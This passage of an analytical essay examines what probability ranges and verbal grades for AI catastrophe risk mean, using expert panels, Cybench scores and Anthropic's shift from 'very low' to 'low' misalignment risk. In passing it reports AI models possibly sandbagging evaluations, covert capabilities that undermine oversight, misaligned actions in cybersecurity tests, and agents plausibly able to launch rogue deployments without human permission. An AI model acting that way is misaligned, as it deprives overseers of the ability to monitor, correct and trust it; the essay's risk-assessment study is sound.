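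Summarising this as "35% to 70%" would give the range of the groups' medians, and individual answers can lie well outside it. A median also does not show how much a group's members disagree. A panel with most answers close to 10% may have the same median as one with a quarter of its answers below 1% and another quarter above 40%. Quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, would distinguish the two panels.

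A panel's estimates can be spread very widely even when every member has one exact credence. Suppose three forecasters put the risk of releasing an AI system at 2%, 4% and 12%. The first two would release it, the third would withhold it, and each is sure which option their own credence supports. The panel's range is 2–12%, but no member has an imprecise credence with that range, so asking them better questions wouldn't narrow it. No member has an indeterminate credence either, because none of them regards the others' numbers as permissible.

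Conversely, if all three thought the evidence left open everything from 1% to 10%, but each wrote down 5% because the form required one number, the panel's estimates would have no spread.

LEAP also collects ranges from individual forecasters. It asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. An individual who gave those answers would be expressing a range of years, 2028 to 2034, with an exact credence of 50% that the first restriction will come within it.

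Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that individual experts' own uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the variation in the forecasts. In a hypothetical example, one expert thinks an event is equally likely to happen in 2030 or 2034, and another thinks it is equally likely in 2034 or 2038. Each expert's two dates are 2 years from that expert's average, and the experts' averages are 2 years from the joint average of 2034. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore 4 within the experts and 4 between them, for a total of 8. A chart of the combined forecasts would run from 2030 to 2038 without showing that half of the variance came from disagreement.

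### Levi on consensus

The spread of a panel's estimates can still become an indeterminate credence if the panel has to act as a group. Levi distinguished the consensus people may reach at the end of an inquiry from the agreement they need to begin one. People who disagree can't start a joint inquiry by assuming that one of them is right. In Levi's view, they should start from what they agree on and suspend judgment on whatever they dispute.

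For probabilities, this means treating as permissible each member's probability function and the weighted averages of those functions that represent possible ways of resolving the dispute. If the three forecasters form a committee, its credal set runs from 2% to 12% and includes values that no member holds, such as 7%. The committee could know everything about its members' opinions and still have no single credence, so its credence is indeterminate in Levi's sense.

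The usual alternative is to average the members' answers, but the mean of the three is 6%, which supports withholding the system, while the median is 4%, which supports releasing it. The choice of average can matter in real surveys too. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and researchers working on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Under Levi's approach, the committee doesn't have to choose an average. Releasing and withholding are both E-admissible, and the committee can use a second test, such as security, to decide between them.

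Levi's approach gives outliers a lot of influence. If a thousand forecasters say 3% and one more says 90%, the mean hardly changes, but the group's range becomes 3–90%. The group therefore needs a standard for deciding whose estimates to include, and people on opposite sides of a dispute about AI risk may not agree on one.

In one exercise, 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The concerned side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side at 0.12%. If they had needed to make a joint decision, Levi's common ground would have been the range from 0.12% to 20%. The participants looked for questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds, which is a sensible way to move from such common ground towards a real consensus.

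LEAP's panelists answer surveys but don't make decisions together, so there is little reason to attribute an indeterminate credence to the panel as a whole. A regulator could use the answers as evidence to form a single credence instead of adopting the panel's range, or it could decide that no single number is warranted because well-informed people disagree.

### Ranges across scenarios

LEAP also asked about a global catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The forecasters gave separate answers for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

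| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The last row looks like a range of 2–10%, but its two numbers answer different questions. An expert can be completely sure of both and still lack an overall estimate until they decide how likely each scenario is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and *w* were the probability of rapid progress, the overall risk would be:

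2% × (1 − *w*) + 10% × *w* = 2% + 8% × *w*

Suppose *w* is between 20% and 60%, which puts the overall risk between 3.6% and 6.8%. An expert who has one value of *w* in that range but can't identify it has an imprecise credence in the catastrophe. If the evidence supports no single value of *w*, the credence is indeterminate. If several experts each have an exact value, the range is a panel spread. The overall range is 3.6–6.8% in all three cases, so what it represents depends on what the range for *w* represents.

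An evaluator who thinks no weights are warranted is left with the full 2–10% range. Jackson and colleagues observe that research on catastrophic AI risk usually describes several disputed scenarios without assigning them explicit probabilities. Readers then have to supply the weights themselves, and may not notice they are doing so.

Suitable weights are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gives a figure of 23% for rapid progress, which would make the overall risk about 3.8%. But the survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose rapid progress as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. Two experts could both answer 23% while holding very different views about how likely rapid progress is. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose it, while the other thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a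 77% chance that nobody will. The institute reworded its post after readers pointed out the problem. The figure is also from 2025, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts have since raised their expectations of AI's impact.

LEAP's earlier surveys also included a scenario of moderate progress, which the formula leaves out. If the risk under moderate progress were 4%, for example, weights of 30% on slow, 50% on moderate and 20% on rapid progress would give an overall risk of 4.6%.

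Even with good weights, combining medians doesn't give the median expert's overall risk. Here are three imaginary experts:

| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Probability of rapid progress | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 1% | 10% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Expert B | 2% | 5% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Expert C | 5% | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Median of the column | 2% | 10% | 40% | 3.2% |

Putting the medians of the first three columns into the formula gives 5.2%, but the median of the experts' own overall risk estimates is 3.2%. The "median expert" in a survey is often a different person for each question, so the medians needn't fit together as one person's beliefs would.

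The solution is to do the calculation for each expert before taking a median. LEAP did this for a related question, the share of all global catastrophic risk that comes from AI. It calculated this share for each respondent, and the median was about 67% under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress. If LEAP also asked respondents how likely each scenario is, it could calculate each respondent's overall risk in the same way.

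### One-sided bounds

Some estimates give only one end of a range. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%. Hubinger might have an exact credence, such as 15%, and prefer to state only a lower bound. Alternatively, Hubinger might have a single credence that is hard to identify precisely but is clearly above 10%, or might regard a range of probabilities above 10% as permissible.

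The way people talk about such numbers slightly favours the view that each reflects a single credence. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI insiders use "p(doom)" as shorthand for a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe, though there is no scientific way to determine the odds. A best guess is one number, even if the person reports only a bound on it. But someone with an indeterminate credence may well answer the same question in the same terms.

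Sometimes the bound comes from whoever summarised the estimates. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) covers a survey of 272 AI experts and gives their probability for 18 out of 24 risks only as more than 10%. The experts had assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, so more exact figures exist. Looking them up would narrow the range without anyone reassessing AI risk.

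A bound is enough for some decisions. If a developer's credence in a disaster is above 10%, withholding the system is the best option in the release decision, whether the credence is 11%, 40% or the whole range between them. If the break-even point were 20%, the bound wouldn't settle the decision, and the developer would need to know what kind of credence it described. Hubinger's estimate can't be used directly in such a calculation, because it concerns AI as a whole over a decade. Hubinger judges the risk from current models to be low.

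### Intervals for a measured capability

Evaluators also report statistical intervals for test results, and these needn't describe anyone's credence. Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, as one of their measures of what AI could do in late 2025. That score means 22 of the 40 challenges were solved, and the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 70%.

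The 95% describes the method of calculation. If researchers repeatedly drew 40 challenges at random from a large pool and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate on the pool. This doesn't imply that anyone should be 95% confident in the particular interval from 40% to 70%. To get a credence from the test result, a person also needs a prior opinion about the success rate.

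Suppose someone starts out thinking every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then sees the model succeed in 22 of 40 attempts. Their credence that it will solve another challenge from the same pool is now 23/42, or about 55%. They have a single credence, although they remain unsure of the true rate.

Someone might regard several starting points as permissible, from reasoning as if they had already seen two failures to reasoning as if they had already seen two successes. Their credence that the model will solve the next challenge is then indeterminate, from 22/42 to 24/42, or about 52% to 57%. This range is much narrower than the confidence interval because it reflects how far the conclusion depends on the starting point, while the confidence interval reflects how much the score could vary with the choice of challenges.

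A confidence interval also accounts only for random sampling error. Cybench's designers chose its challenges deliberately, and real attacks may differ from all of them. Evaluators may also fail to get the best performance out of a model, or the model may deliberately underperform. SaferAI's method paper warns that this last kind of error would lead to underestimates in all of its risk models at once, and that the probability of such an error could matter more than any other input. Running 4,000 challenges instead of 40 would shrink the confidence interval to about a tenth of its width without making such an error any less likely.

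## What ratings such as "very low" and "low" represent

Some evaluators grade risk in words. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means, roughly, that an AI system acts in ways its developers would reject if they fully understood them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic cited "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The blogger thezvi goes through the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* and concludes that the risk is very low if the claims hold, but that "in an abundance of caution" Anthropic rates it low "due to increased uncertainty".

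So Anthropic changed the rating while mostly standing by the argument for the old one. Its credence in a catastrophe may have risen because it trusted the argument less. It may have come to regard a wider range of probabilities as permissible, and rated the risk by the top of that range. Or it may have kept the same beliefs and added a margin of caution when it chose the new rating.

### Earlier ratings

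*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic again rated the risk "very low" in February 2026. In April, it described the overall risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models, so "very low" must cover a range of risks. The change in August might have been another small rise that happened to cross the boundary.

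Anthropic has also confused the two grades at least once. The summary of its document on Claude Mythos 5, a later model, described the alignment risk as "low", while the main text described it as "very low". On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low". The error was probably an editing slip, but seven weeks later the company chose "low" on purpose. A reader who saw only the two summaries couldn't have known that the first "low" was a mistake and the second was intended.

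### Whether the grades stand for numbers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires its risk reports to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, for each threat and overall. These requirements don't assign a probability to any rating. The policy does use numbers elsewhere; one of its thresholds for automated research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress.

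The ratings "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition that thezvi knows of, and thezvi thinks the choice between them depends partly on feel. Given the same argument, thezvi was inclined to say "medium". Readers may still expect figures, because Anthropic (2026) has said its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

The event is also loosely defined. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and deliberately doesn't adopt a legal threshold like the one in California's SB 53. Two people with the same beliefs about AI could therefore give different probabilities if they disagree about which harms count.

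Someone could reasonably call both 0.01% and 1% "very low". If the disaster has a utility of −190, the difference doesn't affect the release decision, since both are well below the break-even point of 5%. But such a disaster is mild compared with the harms in Anthropic's policy. If its utility is −9,990 instead, the expected utility of release is 10 − 10,000*p*, and the break-even point falls to 0.1%. The expected utility is then 9 at a risk of 0.01% and −90 at a risk of 1%, so the developer can't decide from the words "very low" alone.

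As thezvi sets out the argument, Anthropic divides misalignment into three types and treats the risk from each as the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the fraction of that harm that is not prevented. Anthropic fills in this formula with verbal estimates. It rates hidden misalignment with very broad effects on a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

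One reader might take this to mean a 1% chance of such misalignment and a 30% chance that nobody stops it, and then assume a 10% chance that it leads to a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.03%. Another reader might use 5%, 50% and 50%, which gives 1.25%. Both readings fit Anthropic's words, but the results differ by a factor of about 40.

The lack of a scale also makes it hard to check whether the grades are consistent. Anthropic calls the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low". The overall risk must then be at least "low" too, thezvi points out, with or without the recent incidents, because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that "very low" applied only to the risks its main argument covers, which exclude engineered misalignment. It could also have used "low" loosely in one place and as a formal grade in the other.

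### A higher credence because the argument may be wrong

An argument that a disaster is very unlikely may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that the probability to act on has to include this possibility:

risk = trust × (risk if the argument is sound) + (1 − trust) × (risk if it is flawed)

Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident that an argument for a 0.1% risk is sound, and would put the risk at 5% if it weren't. The evaluator's credence should be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. This is almost six times the argument's 0.1%, and about 85% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

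Refining an argument like this does little to lower the evaluator's credence. If further work cut the argument's figure from 0.1% to 0.01%, the credence would still be 0.51%. Raising trust in the argument from 90% to 99%, with the figure still at 0.1%, would lower the credence to 0.15%.

Reduced trust in the argument could explain Anthropic's decision. If "very low" ended at 0.5% (an invented boundary), 95% trust in the argument would give a credence of about 0.35%, which rates as "very low". If the incidents reduced that trust to 90%, the credence would rise to 0.59%, which rates as "low". The estimate from the argument itself would still be 0.1%, so Anthropic could truthfully say that the argument supports "very low". thezvi justifies the new rating in the same way, writing that even someone who accepted all of Anthropic's main claims should leave enough room for error to call the risk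 "low".

The Next Web describes the change as a response to uncertainty rather than new evidence. On this explanation, it is a response to both, because the incidents are new evidence about how far to trust the argument. Greater uncertainty can raise an estimate as well as make it less firm. A risk of 0.1% can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points but can rise by far more, so doubt about it usually pushes the average up.

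Anthropic reasoned similarly about chemical and biological weapons. It changed its February rating for that threat from "very low" to "low" after discovering a gap in its safeguards that had gone unnoticed for months. It made the change partly because its safeguards in February had been weaker than it thought. But Anthropic also wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

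### How much to trust a safety case

The 90% figure needs a basis. Anthropic's argument is a kind of safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, built from claims that each need evidence. One way to judge confidence in a safety case is to put a number on the doubt about each claim and then combine the numbers.

Anthropic's case has eight main claims. Suppose the conclusion needs all eight, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. The chance that at least one is false depends on how the claims are related:

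| How the doubts are related | Chance that some claim is false | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claims are all true or all false together | 5% | 0.35% |
| The claims are independent | 34% | 1.7% |
| At most one claim can be false | 40% | 2.1% |

The last column again assumes a risk of 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. Adding up the doubts, as in the bottom row, gives an upper limit on the chance of a flaw, which a reviewer can use without knowing how the claims are related. Even if every step of a case looks solid, the case as a whole may deserve much less than 95% confidence.

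The claims in Anthropic's case are clearly not independent. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them undermine oversight unnoticed. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. This dependence makes a flaw somewhere in the case less likely than if the claims were independent. But it also means that several reasons for reassurance would disappear at once if this claim failed, so 5% may be too low an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed.

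The reviewer's numbers are also judgments, even if the total looks precise. The exercise is probably most useful for finding which claims contribute most of the doubt.

### A wider range of permissible probabilities

It is much harder to justify the 5%. To estimate it, Anthropic would have to set aside its main argument and ask how dangerous its models are without it. Here is the overall risk for several values of both inputs:

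| Risk if the argument is flawed | 95% trust | 90% trust | 80% trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.19% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 0.35% | 0.59% | 1.08% |
| 20% | 1.10% | 2.09% | 4.08% |

A strict Bayesian who isn't sure which row to use can assign each row a weight. With 90% trust in the argument and equal weights on the three rows, the credence is 0.96%. Someone who thinks the evidence doesn't support any particular weights has an indeterminate credence. In the middle column, it ranges from 0.19% to 2.09% if values between the rows are also permissible.

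On this explanation, the incidents made more probabilities permissible. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of the most important incidents, which came from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The transcripts could be reassuring or alarming, and it may be hard to say how likely each is. Suppose the permissible range was 0.15% to 0.35% before the incidents and 0.19% to 2.09% afterwards. The bottom of the range hardly moves, so the arguments still support "very low" under some permissible functions. A rating based on the top of the range, which the worst-case rule also uses for many decisions, would rise to "low".

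There is some evidence of a disagreement that could have produced such a range. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 check the draft against internal messages and documents, and published the resulting review. The Next Web quotes the review as calling the decision to raise the rating "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. If they disagreed about the probability and had to agree on a rating, then on Levi's view they should have treated both sides' probabilities as permissible until they settled the question.

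But Anthropic doesn't mention a range or its upper end in the quoted explanation. A wider set of probabilities doesn't imply a higher rating without a rule that connects the two, and someone could just as easily grade the risk by the middle of the range.

### A margin of caution

According to rud.is, Anthropic applied a "precautionary bump" that it doesn't think its formal reasoning requires. If so, the people who chose the rating might have had a credence of 0.3% both before and after the incidents, and they would have deliberately overstated it by choosing "low".

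A person with a single credence can have good reasons to publish a more cautious rating than the one they think is most likely correct. Suppose Anthropic thinks that rating the risk "very low" when it should be "low" is ten times as bad as the opposite mistake. Publishing "low" is then the better choice whenever the chance that it is correct is above 1 in 11 (about 9%), so Anthropic could be 85% sure that "very low" is right and still publish "low".

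The policy is slight evidence against this explanation, because in it Anthropic promises reports that are direct and candid "about how we see the risks", and a rating it doesn't believe would fit badly with that promise. But Anthropic said openly that its arguments probably support the lower rating, so a careful reader wouldn't be misled. Readers who see only the word "low" may be misled, and a regulator who adds their own safety margin will be adding it to a rating that already includes one.

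### What would separate the explanations

The wording alone doesn't settle the matter. "Increased uncertainty" suits a higher credence or a wider range, while "an abundance of caution" suggests a margin, since a company whose credence had clearly risen into the "low" range would have no need to call the rating cautious. Better evidence would come from the people who chose it:

| Evidence | Higher credence | Wider range | Margin of caution |
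| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their best guesses before and after the incidents | Went up | They have none that they think is justified | Stayed the same |
| The subject of the internal dispute | How far to trust the argument | Which probabilities to rule out | Which word to publish |
| Decisions that depended on the risk | Used the higher figure | Depended on a rule for choosing under indeterminacy | Used the old figure |

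The last row may be the most practical, because decisions leave records. The policy requires Anthropic to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If Anthropic used a higher probability in its internal calculations after the incidents, that would be good evidence that its credence had risen.

Later changes in the rating will probably be less informative. In an assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic judged that Claude's actions were misaligned but stayed "within a narrow scope". If this judgment restored the company's trust in its argument to 95%, its credence would fall back to 0.35%. The judgment would also be a reason to narrow a range or drop a precaution, so a return to "very low" would fit all three explanations.

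Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" of automated research than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models. If lower confidence is enough to raise a rating, the one for automated research should have gone up too, unless the grade was wide enough to include the change. It isn't clear whether Anthropic raised it, because rud.is describes it as staying at "low", while an outside review gives the February rating as "very low".

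### When a rating is right but its argument is weak

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote that review. It examined the argument in Anthropic's February report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR didn't think the report adequately supported this conclusion, and would probably have disagreed with the rating if the report had been its only evidence.

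Much of the evidence came from a survey about how people inside Anthropic used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions weren't detailed enough and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the reasoning, because AI might substantially speed up AI research before automating it completely, and this could be dangerous too.

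METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Since the release of the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had indicated that it couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. METR updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make to the report, but still found the support inadequate.

The formula for flawed arguments shows how both judgments can be right. Suppose METR trusted Anthropic's argument only 30%, but its other evidence put the risk at 0.2% even if the argument failed. Its credence would be 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 0.2% = 0.17%. That is lower than the 0.59% of an evaluator who trusts the argument three times as much but has little other evidence.

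METR accepted a lower rating than Anthropic's February argument could justify, and in August Anthropic chose a higher rating than it thought its own argument required. Readers can't tell from the rating how good the argument is. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by asking outside reviewers separately about the quality of the reasoning and any claims they disagree with.

Similarly, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

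Those weeks without a visible incident are stronger evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have caused one. If the risk was 1% beforehand and a dangerous model had a 30% chance of causing a visible incident in that time, a few weeks without one lower the risk to 0.7%. They lower it less if the model would wait before misbehaving, and more if it would misbehave often and openly.

### What "plausibly" leaves open

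In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The report's summary concludes that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but didn't have the means to make them highly robust. The summary doesn't give a probability for either claim.

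Readers could take "plausibly" to mean 5% or 50%. It also isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's "very low", because being able to start a small rogue deployment is much less than causing a catastrophe. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the agents had the means, motive and opportunity, a 10% chance that they would then act on them, and a 1% chance that this would end in a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe would be 0.03%, which many people would call very low.

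"Plausibly" fits a single credence that METR preferred not to state, but it also fits an indeterminate credence rather well. It could mean that at least one permissible probability function gives the claim a substantial probability. The flat denial that the agents could make a rogue deployment highly robust could mean that every permissible function gives that claim a tiny probability. METR doesn't specify in its summary which kind of credence it meant.

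Relationships with the companies may also have affected METR's wording. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with them, and that they could withdraw from the exercise without public notice. In some cases, METR left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Pressure to keep companies involved would tend to make an outside evaluator's wording less alarming, whereas Anthropic's margin of caution, if it added one, made its rating more alarming than its beliefs. METR stands by its conclusions.

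METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its approach could make that increase easier to follow than a change in Anthropic's ratings. Anthropic rates roughly the same kind of catastrophe each time and changes the word, so readers have to guess how far apart "very low" and "low" are. METR can keep the word "plausibly" and apply it to more robust deployments. If it uses the word the same way both times, readers can compare the deployments without knowing exactly what probability the word stands for.

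## Deciding which reading applies and reporting it

When a report puts the risk of disaster between 1% and 10%, a reader can usually learn more by questioning the evaluator than by studying the wording.

### Questions to ask the evaluator

The easiest thing to find out is whose belief the range describes. If it is the spread of a panel's answers, a confidence interval for a test result or a pair of estimates for different scenarios, it may not describe anyone's belief. This is often clear from the report's methods section. If a person or committee says the range is their own view, that doesn't settle whether their credence is imprecise or indeterminate, because both kinds belong to somebody. The people who signed the report are worth asking as well as those who supplied the numbers, since a review committee may have adopted a panel's spread as its own belief.

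If the range comes from one reviewer, we can ask whether more careful questioning would narrow it without new evidence. She could spend a day rereading the file, split the risk into steps and compare its probability with that of drawing a marked ball from an urn. If her range narrows to 3–4%, most of the original width was imprecision. If it hardly narrows, an indeterminate credence is more likely, though she may just have reached the limits of her self-knowledge.

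Questioning can also give people a number they didn't have before, as it may have done for those who saw 8 million before 2 million in the census experiment. One check is to question similar reviewers from different starting points. If those who first consider 1% end up near 2%, and those who first consider 10% end up near 8%, the procedure probably produced the answers.

Asking whether new evidence would narrow the range is less helpful, because evidence can narrow either kind. A range that evidence could narrow but questioning can't is more informative. But this pattern fits even the engineer who was unsure of a component's failure rate and had an exact credence of 5.5%, so we should also ask for a single number.

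Suppose the reviewer has to print one number and chooses 4%. Would she object if a colleague changed it to 7%? If her credence really is about 4%, she should, because the change misstates her view and reverses the release decision. If her credence is indeterminate, she should say that the evidence doesn't favor 4% over 7%. A change to 4.2% would be a poor test, since hardly anyone could detect the difference in their own mind. I think this question is the most revealing, but only if she answers it candidly. A reviewer with an indeterminate credence might still defend 4% because she is a strict Bayesian who believes she ought to have a number, or because she is afraid of looking ignorant.

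Her choices provide a check that doesn't rely on what she says about herself. If, like the developer in the earlier example, she recommends release one day and an emergency team the next without learning anything new, no single credence fits both recommendations. Either one of them was a mistake or her credence is indeterminate. But choices that do fit one number prove little, because a person with an indeterminate credence might use 4% every time to be consistent. Insensitivity to small improvements doesn't show which reading applies either.

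Companies' choices are harder to interpret. Different people may have made them, and the emergency team may exist only because a lawyer insisted on it.

### Matching the range to a decision rule

| Why the range is wide | What it represents | How to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The evaluator can't pin down their own credence | An imprecise credence | Estimate the credence, then maximise expected utility |
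| The evidence supports no single number | An indeterminate credence | Keep the E-admissible options, then apply a stated second test, such as security |
| A failure rate is unknown, but its possible values have probabilities | One exact credence | Use the mean for a single decision and the whole distribution for repeated ones |
| Experts disagree | The spread of a panel | Use the answers as evidence, or treat them as a credal set if the panel must act together |
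| Nobody has weighted the scenarios | Several conditional estimates | Supply weights, or treat the overall risk as indeterminate if none are warranted |

The second row follows Levi, and someone who prefers another of the rules for indeterminate credences can substitute it.

A range can also be wide for several reasons at once. Suppose a disaster will happen if a model is dangerous and its safeguards fail. The reviewer thinks the evidence leaves open every probability from 5% to 25% that the model is dangerous. She has a single credence that the safeguards would fail against a dangerous model, but can only place it between 20% and 40%. Her lowest figure for a disaster is 5% × 20% = 1%, and her highest is 25% × 40% = 10%.

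She should deal with the imprecise part first. If questioning reveals that her credence in safeguard failure is 30%, the range for a disaster shrinks to 1.5–7.5%. The remaining width is indeterminate, so she needs one of the rules for indeterminate credences. If her credence turns out to be 20%, the range becomes 1–5%, and release is never worse than withholding under any function she permits. If she had applied the worst-case rule to the full 1–10%, she would have withheld the system partly because she hadn't examined her own opinion.

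### The reader's own credence

The table is for evaluators and for readers who have decided to adopt an evaluator's beliefs. Other readers should treat the report as evidence and work out how it affects their own beliefs.

A precise report can leave a reader with an indeterminate credence. Suppose a regulator considers any credence in disaster from 1% to 10% permissible, and an evaluator reports a credence of exactly 3%. The regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that the evaluator would give this figure for a harmless system. For one that will cause a disaster, she thinks the chance could be anywhere from 20%, which would make the report quite informative, to 80%, which would make it worthless. After she updates, her range is about 0.25% to 10%, so the report has lowered the bottom of her range but not the top.

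A regulator can also reasonably have a more precise credence than the evaluator does. Suppose the evaluator who gave 1–10% to each of 200 claims about AI systems insists that no number in that range is better than another. If the regulator finds that 8 of the claims came true, she could reasonably have a credence of about 4% in the next one, as long as she knows nothing special about it. She has no such record for catastrophes, so she may have to rely more on the evaluator's reasons for those.

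### A point estimate and its resilience

Gregory Lewis, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that people who are very unsure of an estimate should still state it exactly. They should also say how resilient it is, meaning how little they expect it to change with more evidence or thought. His example is someone who puts the chance of a famine in South Sudan at 12% and would expect that estimate to change by 6% after another five hours' work.

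Lewis objects to "roughly 10%" partly because a reader can't tell whether "roughly" allows for 12% or for 30%. Rounding errors also carry through calculations. Rounding 12% to 10% understates the probability by a sixth. If an attack has three steps that each have a 12% chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones did, rounding each step to 10% reduces the overall probability from 0.17% to 0.1%.

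One reply is that a decision that changes when the estimate moves between 10% and 12% is too fragile to take seriously. Lewis answers that this fragility is a reason to work on the estimate. If there is no time, or further work doesn't help, he would act on the unrounded figure because it is still slightly more accurate on average.

A decision-maker can use a statement of resilience to decide whether to wait. Suppose a developer's credence in a disaster is 4%, release has an expected utility of 2 at that credence, and withholding has a utility of 0. A week's work is equally likely to move the credence to 2% or 6%. At 2% the developer will release, with an expected utility of 6, and at 6% the developer will withhold. The average is 3, which is 1 more than the expected utility of releasing now, so the week is worth 1 unit. If the work would move the credence only to 3.5% or 4.5%, the developer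 will release either way and the week is worth nothing.

Lewis also suggests comparing the estimate with a better forecaster's. A person might say "12%" and add that they are 95% sure the median superforecaster would say between 0% and 45%. This wide interval is a prediction about other people's answers, and the person still has a credence of exactly 12%. Similarly, a forecaster who says only "30–50%" may have a credence of 37% today and mean that it would probably end up in that range after more thought.

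This format has no place for an indeterminate credence, because the evaluator has no point estimate to report with the resilience. Lewis's advice to act on the unrounded estimate also assumes that there is one. Resilience can't substitute for the missing information. In the urn with 60 black or yellow balls, the range for black is completely resilient to thought and will stay at 0 to 2/3 however long anyone thinks about it, but counting the balls would reduce it to a single number. An evaluator could usefully report the resilience of the two ends, but that wouldn't help anyone choose a number between them.

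### What rounding costs

Lewis's case rests partly on *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. To imitate vaguer language, they rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider band and measured how much the Brier score worsened. Two bands represented phrases such as "we judge", and three bands represented low, moderate and high confidence.

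| Bands | Average increase in Brier score, all forecasters | Average increase in Brier score, superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven, as US intelligence guidelines recommend | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three of equal width | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two of equal width | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentage increases look so large partly because their original scores were very low. If someone gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen, rounding the forecast to 7% multiplies the score by 49 but only raises it from 0.0001 to 0.0049. The median increases for superforecasters were smaller, ranging from 1.7% in the top row to 142% in the bottom row.

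The lowest band matters most for AI risk. With seven equal bands it runs from 0 to 14%, so 1% and 10% both become 7%, and a developer with a credence of 1% would wrongly withhold the system. Rounding within this band made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average. Across all forecasters, scores worsened by 3.4% on average, but the median score improved slightly, so a typical forecaster's very low probabilities may be too extreme to trust much. The US guidelines do better than equal bands partly because their bands are narrow near 0 and 100%. Evaluators who insist on verbal grades for catastrophic risks should probably use similarly narrow bands.

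Friedman and colleagues found that an hour's training in probabilistic reasoning helped people make finer distinctions between probabilities, and that education and numeracy predicted little of this ability once they accounted for forecasting skill. That is encouraging for evaluators who think they are bad with numbers. But the volunteers made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, and nobody knows whether the benefits of precision extend to events decades away.

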